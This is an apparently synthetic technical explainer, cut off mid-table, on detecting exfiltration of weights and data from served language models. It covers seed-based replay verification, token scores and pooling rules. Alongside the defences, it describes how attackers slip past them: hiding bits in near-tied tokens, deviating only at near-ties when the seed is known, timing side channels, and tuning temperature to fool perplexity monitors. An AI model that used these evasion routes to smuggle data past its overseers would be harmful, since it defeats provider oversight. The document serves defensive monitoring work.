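# Detecting data exfiltration from deployed AI models by pooling suspicion scores across outputs

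## What can leak from a served model, and why one output proves little

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from a system. If the system is a public large language model, the data can leave in the model's answers, which the company running it has to send out anyway. One defence is a monitor that scores how odd each answer looks, combines many of these scores, and raises an alarm when the combined score is too high. Much of the difficulty is in combining the scores, because a careful attacker makes sure that no single answer looks very odd.

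A served model is one that its owner, the provider, runs on its own machines and lets other people use over a network. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training and which users never see. A user opens an account and sends a text prompt. An inference server, a machine with a copy of the weights, then produces the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler uses pseudorandom numbers to pick one. The sampling seed determines those numbers, so the same prompt and seed should give the same response.

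A model's weights are worth stealing, and so are the parts of its training text that it retains and the capabilities its answers demonstrate, which are expensive to build.

### Weights hidden in responses

An intruder who takes over an inference server has access to the model's weights, but the hard part is moving them out of the data centre unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who does this by steganography, which is hiding a message in ordinary-looking content. Often two next tokens are about equally plausible, and the choice between them can stand for a 0 or a 1. An accomplice outside receives the responses and reads the bits back, while the text still makes sense to anyone else. A provider can cap this channel's bandwidth but cannot close it and still serve customers. *Anytime-valid detection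 of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that the same channel can also carry private prompts or any other data.

In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a tamper-evident log records every prompt, response and seed. A separate, trusted server replays a random part of the log through a clean copy of the model and checks, position by position, whether the served token is the one the seed should produce. A position where the tokens differ is called a token mismatch. The scheme assumes that the intruder can neither alter the log nor predict which entries the provider will check. These assumptions are strong, but if they hold, the provider has a reference answer for every token.

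The reference answer can vary slightly, though. Rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect on four open-weight models with no attack under way. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens mismatched, but 41.2% to 87.2% of complete responses contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove exfiltration.

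### Memorised training text

A user can make a model leak training text even when the server is working as it should. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines "memorisation" as the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, and "extraction" as getting the model to reproduce such data word for word or nearly so. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data, and counts the passage as extracted if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

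Nearly whole books can leak as well. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models using only prompts and responses. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of one Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. But most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% of the text or less.

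Replay doesn't help detect this leak, since every token is what the model should have produced. The provider has the account's history of prompts and responses, and whatever it knows about its own training data. One response that quotes a paragraph from a novel is weak evidence, because a student writing an essay might ask for the same paragraph. But a whole novel is much too long for one response, so extracting it takes many responses, and the evidence accumulates across them.

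### Abilities copied by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copy learns to answer as the original does, but has its own weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation needs no access to the original's weights, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, so someone with only user accounts can distil a model without permission and get around the defences that companies have built to protect their weights. Three US agencies have jointly warned about unauthorised distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

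CNAS, a Washington think tank, sorts what a provider can observe into four kinds of signal: what the prompts ask for, who is asking (the account, the payment card), where on the network the request comes from, and how the requester behaves over time. A developer sees nearly all of this when it serves the model itself, but may see little or nothing when a cloud company does. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the attacker has removed the identity and network traces, leaving only the text of the queries. The attacker uses colluding accounts, which look separate but work for one party, and each sends about as many queries as a typical user.

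*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that reveals little on its own. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many paying customers write similar prompts. The prompt becomes evidence of distillation when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported, about 24,000 accounts made some 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

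### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A suspicion score is a number that a monitor assigns to a single token, output or query. Higher scores mean the item fits benign behaviour less well. In some published scores, though, lower values are more suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, estimate how likely a token is under honest serving with the logged seed, and flipping the sign of that estimate turns it into a suspicion score.

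Scores vary even when nobody is exfiltrating anything. The benign distribution describes that variation. The simplest monitor compares each score $s$ with a fixed threshold $t$ and raises an alarm when $s > t$. Two probabilities then describe how good it is:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr(s > t \mid \text{benign}), \qquad \text{power} = \Pr(s > t \mid \text{attack}).$$

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detected attacks, so a provider that wants fewer false alarms will miss more attacks unless it finds a better score.

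The provider has to calibrate the monitor on real traffic, because no theory supplies the benign distribution of a real service. It collects traffic that it believes to be benign and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of that traffic would exceed it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only deviations that begin after a trusted calibration period. If an intruder was already active during that period, the monitor's baseline includes the attack. Benign traffic also changes with time. Khilar set thresholds once, on the early weeks of a large chat log, and they fired on 12% of later attack-free weeks instead of the intended 1%.

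A false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to each token, response or week, or to the monitor's whole life. Rinberg and colleagues found that in one of their models about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If tokens were independent, about 39% of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one such token. Similarly, a monitor that wrongly fires in 1% of weeks has roughly a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, again assuming independence. Khilar sets a 1% target per week, while Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life, which is far more demanding.

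A window is the set of outputs whose scores the monitor combines. Each window covers one unit over one time span, such as all responses from one server in one day or all queries from one account in one week. A pooling rule is a formula $S = f(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ that turns the $n$ scores in a window into one number, such as their average or maximum. The alarm then depends on $S$, which needs its own calibration because it has its own benign distribution.

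### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A provider that sends 10 million responses a day and checks each one separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per response, would get 10,000 false alarms a day even if no one were attacking. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours a day. For comparison, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its safeguard against distillation below 0.1%, without specifying whether that rate is per response or per something else.

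Suppose an intruder controls one of the provider's 100 equally loaded servers and leaves a faint trace in all of its 100,000 daily responses. If benign scores are normally distributed and the trace raises a score by about a fifth of a standard deviation, an altered response crosses the threshold with probability 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The expected number of alarms per day rises from 10,000 to 10,100. About one alarm in fifty comes from an altered response, and nothing distinguishes it from the other forty-nine. About 99,800 altered responses raise no alarm.

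A stricter threshold does not make the scheme work. If the provider cuts the false-alarm rate to one in a million, its reviewers get a manageable ten false alarms a day, but the faint traces almost never score high enough to be flagged. An altered response would set off an alarm only once every three or four days.

Most alarms would still be false if the monitor tested accounts instead of single outputs. Khilar considers 50 colluding accounts among 100,000, a share of 0.05%. A weekly test of each account with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 innocent users, so even if it caught all 50 colluders, only about one flagged account in 21 would be guilty. Khilar's experiments suggest that it would not catch them. The monitors that judged accounts one by one detected a campaign in at most 1% of weeks, even though colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts.

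Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested single-item alarms on real model outputs, using the token classifier of Rinberg and colleagues. They raised an alarm at the first response that contained a token of the classifier's worst class. They chose this alarm policy themselves, since Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left it open. Over runs of 250 responses, the alarm went off in at least 98.4% of the benign runs on every model, but it never went off against an intruder who could not see the sampling seed. Part of that failure comes from the particular classifier, but one should expect the false alarms from any rule that checks thousands of tokens and can be triggered by a single one.

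### Formula, time horizon and unit

The responses together contain information that no single response does, so the monitor has to combine their scores. Its builder must then choose a formula, a time horizon and a unit. The hypothetical provider with 100 servers shows how much each choice matters.

Counting threshold crossings over the whole service gives 10,100 in a day against an expected 10,000. If responses are independent, chance alone moves that count by about 100 from day to day, so the attack raises it by only one standard deviation, which is too little to act on. Averaging the same day's 10 million scores gives a shift of 6.7 standard errors. The average does better because the count discards every score below the threshold, where nearly all the evidence from a faint trace lies. However, this result is fragile because the average changes by only about 0.002 standard deviations, and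 an ordinary software update or a new fashion in prompts could easily move the benign average by more than that.

Even the crude count detects a sustained attack better over a longer period. The excess grows by 100 alarms each day, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of days. After 25 days the excess reaches five standard deviations, but by then the intruder has had 25 days to send data out. An intruder who worked for one day and stopped would add only 100 alarms to a 25-day total with a standard deviation of 500, and would be harder to spot than with a daily count.

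Suppose the provider uses the same crude count of alarms but keeps it separately for each server. The compromised server produces about 200 alarms in a day instead of the normal 100. Chance variation is about 10, so the excess is ten standard deviations on the first day. But if an intruder controlled all 100 servers and altered 1,000 responses on each, every server's count would rise by only one alarm, too small a rise to detect against chance variation of 10. The total for the whole service would rise by one standard deviation, as before.

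Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no pooling rule is right in general, because the defender does not know in advance how the attacker will spread the activity. It could be in all the tokens sent to one user, in the first token sent to each of many users, or in everything that one graphics processor produces. Even using the mean or the 90th percentile means guessing how the activity is spread.

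Pooling also cannot recover information that is missing from the individual scores. Suppose each score records only whether a response contains a mismatch. On the noisiest model that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, 87.2% of honest responses contain one. An attacker who keeps to that rate cannot be detected from these scores, however many the monitor combines.

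## Scoring a single output by replaying it

A score should measure how far each served token is from the one the sampler would choose with the same seed, as well as whether the response contains a mismatch. Recording only whether there is a mismatch discards most of the information from the replay. To compute the distances, the verifier (the trusted server that replays the response) has to repeat the sampler's choice at every position.

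### How a seed picks a token

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit, with higher logits for more probable tokens. The sampler then uses the logits to choose one token. Many inference engines, including the widely used vLLM, do this with the Gumbel-Max trick. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a replay test based on this trick.

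The sampler usually begins by discarding unlikely tokens. A top-k filter keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. The seed then generates one random number $g_i$ for each token $i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The sampler adds this noise to the logit $\ell_i$ and picks the token with the largest sum:

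$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i z_i.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise affects the choice of token. With Gumbel noise, the sampler chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and $T = 1$.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Seeded noise | Sum |
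|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 2.00 | 57.4% | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| lay | 1.50 | 34.8% | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| ran | 0.00 | 7.8% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With this seed the sampler picks "lay", although over many seeds it would pick "sat" 57.4% of the time. All the randomness is in the noise, which the seed fixes, so a verifier with the seed and exactly the same logits would get the same token.

### Why an honest server can disagree with the replay

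In practice the logits are not exactly the same. Computers round the result of every addition to limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A logit results from a very long chain of additions, and their order changes from run to run.

The main reason is batching. A busy server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size depends on who else is using the service. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same batch may well give the same result every time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but a user can't control which batch a request lands in. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls the sampler.

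Hardware can also affect the result of a replay. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), successive generations of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) round intermediate results differently inside their matrix units. A calculation nominally in 32-bit precision can also run in a less precise format without the programmer requesting it.

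In the example, "lay" beat "sat" by only 0.05. If rounding on the inference server raises the logit of "sat" by 0.03 and lowers that of "lay" by 0.03, the server picks "sat" while the verifier still gets "lay", which is a benign token mismatch.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of batching alone. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, to remove sampling noise. Across five open-weight models and three benchmarks, changing the batch changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions. This counts only positions before two runs first diverged, because after that the texts are different. The changes happened mostly where two leading tokens were nearly tied. The paper also found that the model's internal state did not drift before the first changed token. This helps replay because it means small errors do not build up over a long response.

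Engineers can also try to remove the noise. *Vosti* (2026) describes an inference engine with a computer-checked proof that two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get the same tokens, whatever else the engine is processing. The proof assumes a fixed deployment and takes the behaviour of the low-level GPU routines as given. If a provider ran such an engine on both servers, it could check that the tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues expect many real services to keep mixing GPU types and software, in which case the verifier has to tolerate some disagreement.

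### One pass over the finished response

A verifier can check a response by generating it again from the same seed and comparing the two, but the comparison stops being useful after the first mismatch. Once the server has written "The cat sat" and the verifier "The cat lay", the two continuations will differ even if both machines ran the model correctly.

The verifier avoids this by feeding the prompt and the served response into the clean model as finished text. This step, called prefill, produces the logits for every position in one pass. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded noise and works out which token should have come next, given the text the server sent. A mismatch then affects the score at its own position and leaves later comparisons valid.

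Prefill is also faster than normal generation because it processes all positions in parallel, whereas generation has to wait for each token before producing the next. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill's throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of generation. The provider also doesn't have to replay every message. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The provider may still fail to recognise the sampled messages that carry hidden data.

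The verifier must copy the sampler exactly, because small differences can ruin the comparison. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of Ollama, an inference engine that skips the random draw when filtering leaves only one token. A verifier that makes the draw anyway will use the wrong random numbers from then on. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to accept or reject, is a bigger complication because the server would have to log how it arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both sketch how to do this, but neither group tested it.

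### The margin and the likelihood score

The simplest token score is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. However, matches are weak evidence of honest sampling. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed responses with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because a language model is often nearly certain of the next token and the sampling noise rarely changes which token is picked. The useful evidence comes from the positions where the noise can change the token, and especially from the size of the disagreement there.

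Token-DiFR, the score that Karvonen and colleagues propose, measures this size directly. It takes the highest sum that the verifier computed and subtracts the sum for the served token:

$$\Delta = \max_i z_i - z_{\text{served}}, \qquad \text{Token-DiFR margin} = \min(\Delta, \Delta_{\max}).$$

The margin $\Delta$ is zero if the server sent the prescribed token. It is infinite if the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have discarded the served token, so the score needs the cap $\Delta_{\max}$. The cap also stops a single extreme value from dominating an average, and its best setting depends on the pooling rule.

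Rinberg and colleagues instead use the estimated probability of the token under honest serving, which they call the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a simple formula for it. Suppose rounding adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each logit. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the probability that rounding closes a gap of $\Delta$ is $\Phi(-\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

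$$\text{fixed-seed likelihood score} = \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Lower values are more suspicious. A token that exactly matches the prescribed one gets the highest possible value, $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$.

The formula simplifies Rinberg and colleagues' estimator, which compares the served token with several leading competitors and averages over simulated errors. Karvonen and colleagues omit the $\sqrt{2}$, which amounts to measuring $\sigma$ on a different scale.

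For the three-token example, the scores are as follows.

| Served token | Margin $\Delta$ | Likelihood score, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Likelihood score, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lay | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| sat | 0.05 | −1.02 | −0.72 |
| ran | 1.25 | −42.2 | −1.67 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.1, rounding easily explains "sat" but cannot plausibly explain "ran". If $\sigma$ is 1, even "ran" looks fairly ordinary. The margin has no such parameter, but the monitor still needs honest traffic to establish which margins are normal.

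Some engines use a single random number instead of Gumbel noise. They lay the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw the number from the seed, and pick the token whose interval contains it. In the example, "sat" would occupy the interval from 0 to 0.574 and "lay" the interval from there to 0.922. A draw of 0.58 gives "lay", but it is so close to the boundary that rounding could explain a served "sat". The score for these engines places a narrow bell curve around the draw and measures how much of the curve falls within the served token's interval.

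### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

Rinberg and colleagues first considered flagging every token whose likelihood score is below a threshold $\tau$. But with Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their models, roughly 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the lowest possible score, as did a large number of tokens with very low probability under the model. No threshold can separate tokens with the same score, so the provider would have to either flag the correctly sampled tokens or accept the improbable ones too.

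Filtering probably accounts for some of these cases, because a small rounding difference can push a token just outside the top-p set, which makes its margin infinite. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same model honestly on setups that differed from the verifier's, the verifier's filters would have discarded 0.11% to 0.24% of the served tokens, compared with 0.01% on a matching setup.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, the logit rank. This is the served token's place when the verifier sorts the vocabulary by logit, before adding noise or applying temperature and filters. Most honestly sampled tokens were among the top 16 or so. With a rank cutoff $R$, the rule has three tiers:

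- A token is safe if its likelihood score is at least $\tau$.
- A token is suspicious if its score is below $\tau$ and its rank is at most $R$.
- A token is dangerous if its score is below $\tau$ and its rank is greater than $R$.

In the experiments, adding the rank check gave a better trade-off between false alarms and leakage than the likelihood score alone. The check helps because a suspicious token is one of only a few candidates, so it can carry only a few bits.

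In the three-token example with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\tau = -5$, $R = 1$ and ranks counted from zero, "lay" and "sat" are safe, and "ran" is dangerous because its score is −42.2 and its rank is 2. If another seed gave "ran" a noise value of 2.50 and left the other two unchanged, "ran" would become the prescribed token. If the server still sent "sat", the margin would be 0.70 and the score would be −14.8, which rounding can hardly explain. But "sat" has the highest logit, so the rule would classify it as suspicious rather than dangerous.

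This is a serious weakness if the provider raises an alarm only for dangerous tokens. The seed-blind intruder that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested cannot see the seed and chooses among tokens with logits close to the highest. Its mismatches can be very wide, but none of its tokens is dangerous because they always rank near the top. An honest sampler, however, occasionally picks a low-ranked token because of the noise. If the replay disagrees at that position, the honest token can meet both conditions for being dangerous. As a result, the alarm in their experiment went off on honest traffic but not during the attack.

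Their settings also made the rule very tolerant. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = -5$, it counts a token as safe unless the token's margin exceeds about 3.5 logits. Other settings, or an alarm that also counted suspicious tokens, could give better results.

Other evidence suggests that low rank is a poor sign of tampering. When batching changed the output, the alternative token was always among the top three in four of the five models that Chu and colleagues studied. In the fifth, a distilled reasoning model, it was outside the top 50 in about 10% of cases.

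### How noisy honest serving is

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed 250 benign responses from each of four open-weight models. Two were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and two were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks.

| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatch | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
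| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

The two dense models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, have similar per-token mismatch rates, but nearly twice as many of Qwen3-32B's responses contain a mismatch. Much of the difference is due to length, since Qwen3-32B's responses averaged about 450 tokens and Llama-3.2-3B's about 210.

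The mismatches also cluster. If the average of 4.61 mismatches per response on Qwen3-30B-A3B occurred independently, about 99% of responses would contain at least one, but only 74.8% did. A monitor that treats tokens as independent would therefore get its false-alarm rate wrong.

Mixture-of-experts models may be noisier because a small rounding error can send a token to a different subnetwork, which changes the logits much more than the error alone would. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to test it. Their measurements may also understate the noise of a busy service, because they ran one request at a time and the servers were not batching requests from different users.

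On all four models, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched where the two leading tokens were closest to a tie, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the gap between them was widest. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain many mismatches at wide gaps, even if the total number of mismatches is normal.

The share of tokens that match on replay can vary with the server's hardware and software, even when the weights are the same. Karvonen and colleagues replayed Qwen3-30B-A3B on an Nvidia H200 GPU with vLLM. Nearly all tokens matched when the server used the same setup, 97% matched when it used an older A100 GPU, and 95% matched when it used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. When they deliberately misconfigured a server to store part of its working memory in 8-bit precision, 96% matched. A correctly configured server with different software therefore had a lower match rate than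 a misconfigured one. Llama 3.1 8B was much more stable, with about 99% of tokens matching on every correctly configured setup.

Commercial services can be noisier than a researcher's own machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and drew the responses as a tree, with a fork wherever they diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree were forks, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on a machine the researchers controlled. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but Rinberg and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the environment in which the hosted model runs.

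A high score can also have a mundane cause, since it shows only that something differs from the reference, not what. *DiFR* explains that anyone can audit a provider of an open-weight model at temperature zero without needing seeds or cooperation, because there is no sampling noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Three diverged clearly from the reference, but two of those were using an older template to format conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

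### Scores that need no seed

A provider that cannot replay with the right seed can still check how plausible the text is. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the served token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy over a text. Both are higher when the text is less plausible.

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen suggested using perplexity to detect weight theft. If a data centre is physically secure, stolen weights have to leave through its internet connection, so a filter there could flag messages whose high perplexity suggests they aren't normal text. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a first defence that takes few resources. It works better than searching for patterns such as long strings of digits, which an intruder can easily avoid by encoding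 the numbers as words. But an intruder can keep the perplexity low by using steganography and picking only plausible tokens.

Cross-entropy does not use the seed. In the three-token example, it is 0.55 for "sat", 1.05 for "lay" and 2.55 for "ran", so the correct token, "lay", looks more suspicious than "sat", which the server should not have sent. Over many tokens, cross-entropy can show that the text is too surprising or too predictable on average, but not that the server picked the wrong one of two plausible words.

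Cross-entropy also depends heavily on the subject of the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers, even if the model sampled both correctly.

They then tested whether a dishonest provider could cheat the score, in this case to save money rather than to smuggle data out. The provider served Llama 3.1 8B with either its weights compressed to 4 bits or part of its working memory compressed to 8 bits. Compression made the responses slightly less likely under the reference model, raising the average cross-entropy from about 0.50 to 0.56 and 0.53 respectively. To compensate, the provider made the sampler favour likely tokens by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 and 0.96. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected both changes reliably. With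 the 4-bit weights, the average Token-DiFR margin even rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, compared with less than 0.01 for honest serving.

The adjusted responses had average cross-entropies of 0.46 and 0.48, slightly below the honest value, but the detectors flagged only unusually high values. A detector that also flagged low values might have caught this provider. However, a more careful provider could get closer to the honest average, and on another model, Qwen3-8B, the adjusted averages were within about 0.01 of it. Very different sets of tokens can have the same average cross-entropy, but the seed leaves almost no choice about which token to send.

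Karvonen and colleagues recommend cross-entropy when seeds are unavailable, although it needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some problems, such as compressed weights. In one case, on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a baseline that combined several honest setups, it detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, while the average Token-DiFR margin did not. A higher temperature makes the whole text a little more surprising, which is what cross-entropy measures.

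### What the provider has to trust

All the scores based on replay depend on the verifier being honest. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the verifier is easier to protect than an inference server, because it can be slow, run simple code and stay almost completely cut off from the network. If the provider suspects that an intruder has altered its current software, it can use a version from before the break-in as the reference. The verifier also holds a copy of the weights, so the provider has to restrict what the verifier can send out.

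The logs have to be complete and tamper-evident. If an intruder could log the correct response and send the user a different one, replaying the logged response would not reveal the swap. Logging therefore happens at the gateway between the inference server and the outside world. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the records in a Merkle tree, a structure of cryptographic fingerprints in which changing any record also changes the top fingerprint. If other systems keep copies of old fingerprints, an intruder would have to break into all of them to rewrite the log unnoticed.

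The scheme also assumes there are no side channels, meaning ways of sending information other than through the tokens. A compromised server could send every prescribed token and hide a message in the delays between them, and the replay would still give that response a perfect score. The provider needs separate defences against this, such as sending responses at a steady pace, and it must also block any outgoing message that does not answer a logged request.

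Finally, the intruder must not control the seeds. An intruder who could choose the server's seeds could send data through that choice, and every token would still match the replay. Rinberg and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this, since their main threat model lets outside attackers set seeds but their appendix says that the adversary cannot influence them. The appendix's stricter assumption is safer because it rules out this channel.

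Keeping the seed secret may be impossible once an intruder controls the whole server. To keep it secret, the provider would have to sample on an isolated machine, or reveal the random numbers only after the server has committed to a token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore also test an intruder who knows the seed. This intruder can calculate the prescribed token and its margin in advance, and deviate only at near-ties, where honest servers often produce mismatches too.

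## Averages, percentiles and maxima as pooling rules

Rinberg and colleagues do not recommend a pooling rule, because any such rule is a guess about how the attacker behaves. Statisticians who combine the results of many experiments face the same difficulty. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) describes an old theorem that any rule whose pooled suspicion score never falls when one of its inputs becomes more suspicious is the best possible rule in some situation. Almost any sensible pooling rule is therefore ideal against some kind of attacker, and the provider needs to know which kind.

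To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that a window holds $n$ independent scores and that benign scores follow a standard normal distribution. An attack adds $\mu$ to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the scores, or $\varepsilon n$ of them. The attack's z-value is the average amount by which it moves the pooled number, divided by that number's standard deviation when all outputs are benign. A provider that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate per window sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. It then catches half of attacks with a z-value of 2.33 and about 99% of those with a z-value of 4.65.

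### The mean

The mean adds up the scores and divides by $n$. For a fixed window size, the sum is the same rule on a different scale. The benign mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$ and the attack raises it by $\varepsilon\mu$, so

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\mu.$$

When scores are averaged, detection depends only on the total shift, $\varepsilon n\mu$. With 10,000 scores, an attack reaches the threshold when its total shift is about 233, whether it adds 0.0233 to every score or 2.33 to a hundred of them.

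The mean is suited to detecting an attacker who raises the score of every output slightly. If all the shifts are equal and the scores are normal, no other rule does better. The mean misses an attacker who raises a few scores by a large amount. Twenty outputs raised by 6 add only 120 to the total, even though a benign score reaches 6 only about once in a billion outputs and an analyst who saw any of the twenty would investigate.

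As the window size $n$ increases, the z-value grows as $\sqrt n$ if the attacker alters a fixed share of outputs, but shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the attacker alters a fixed number and stops.

### The clipped mean

Real scores have rare, extreme values even when nobody is attacking. A clipped mean replaces every score above a cap $c$ with $c$ before averaging:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(s_i, c).$$

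Suppose ordinary benign scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but rounding errors add 10 to one score in a thousand. Those rare scores account for about 90% of the variance. Capping scores at 1 cuts the variance by a factor of ten, so the provider needs only a tenth as many scores to detect a small shift that affects all of them.

Capping scores at 1 makes it harder for the provider to detect an attacker whose evidence consists of a few scores near 10. Each of those scores now counts for a tenth of its former value, while the noise has fallen only by a factor of 3.2, so the attack's z-value falls by a factor of about three. Clipping therefore makes the mean even more specialized for the attack it already detects best, which raises every score slightly.

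### Percentiles and counts

A percentile rule sorts the scores in the window and uses the score at a chosen rank. The 90th percentile is the value that 10% of the scores exceed. A counting rule fixes a cutoff $t$ in advance and counts the scores above it. The two rules are nearly the same test, since the 90th percentile of a window exceeds $t$ exactly when more than 10% of its scores do.

Write $Q(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. A benign score passes the cutoff with probability $Q(t)$ and a raised one with probability $Q(t-\mu)$, which gives

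$$z_{\text{count}} = \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{Q(t-\mu)-Q(t)}{\sqrt{Q(t)\,(1-Q(t))}}.$$

Under these rules, it makes no difference how far a score is above the cutoff, so an attacker gains nothing by lowering a score that stays above it. If 20 of 10,000 outputs have enormous scores, the window's 90th percentile rises by about 0.01, less than the 0.017 it moves by chance alone. It would rise by the same amount if those 20 scores were a million times larger.

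The 90th percentile suits cases where the attacker visibly alters a substantial share of the outputs. Counting scores above the 99th benign percentile suits cases with fewer but stronger traces. This count includes less noise, because only about 100 in 10,000 benign scores pass the cutoff, compared with 1,000 at the 90th percentile. But it discards nearly all the evidence from an attacker who shifts every score slightly, since few of those scores pass the cutoff.

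### The maximum

The maximum raises an alarm if any single score is high enough. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold $t$ has to satisfy $(1-Q(t))^n = 0.99$. With 10,000 scores that makes $t$ about 4.75. If the attack touches a small part of the window, the power is

$$\text{power} \approx 1 - 0.99\,\bigl(1-Q(t-\mu)\bigr)^{\varepsilon n}.$$

Taking the maximum catches an attacker only if at least one output scores very high, so it misses a patient attacker who never produces such an output, however long the attack lasts. It does work well on large windows, at least if the scores are normally distributed. Going from 10,000 scores to 10 million raises the threshold only from 4.75 to about 6.0, so an output that scores 8 still exceeds it.

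Heavy-tailed scores remove that advantage. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that goes off at the first token rated "dangerous", which is a maximum rule on a three-value scale. Honest servers produce such tokens often enough to set it off in nearly every run.

### Three attackers compared

The table shows four rules applied to a window of 10,000 scores. The first number is the z-value, and the percentage is the approximate power at a 1% false-alarm rate. The maximum has no useful z-value because its distribution is far from normal.

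| Pooling rule | All 10,000 outputs raised by 0.05 | 100 outputs raised by 2.5 | 20 outputs raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 (over 99%) | 2.5 (57%) | 1.2 (13%) |
| Share above the benign 90th percentile | 3.0 (74%) | 2.6 (61%) | 0.6 (4%) |
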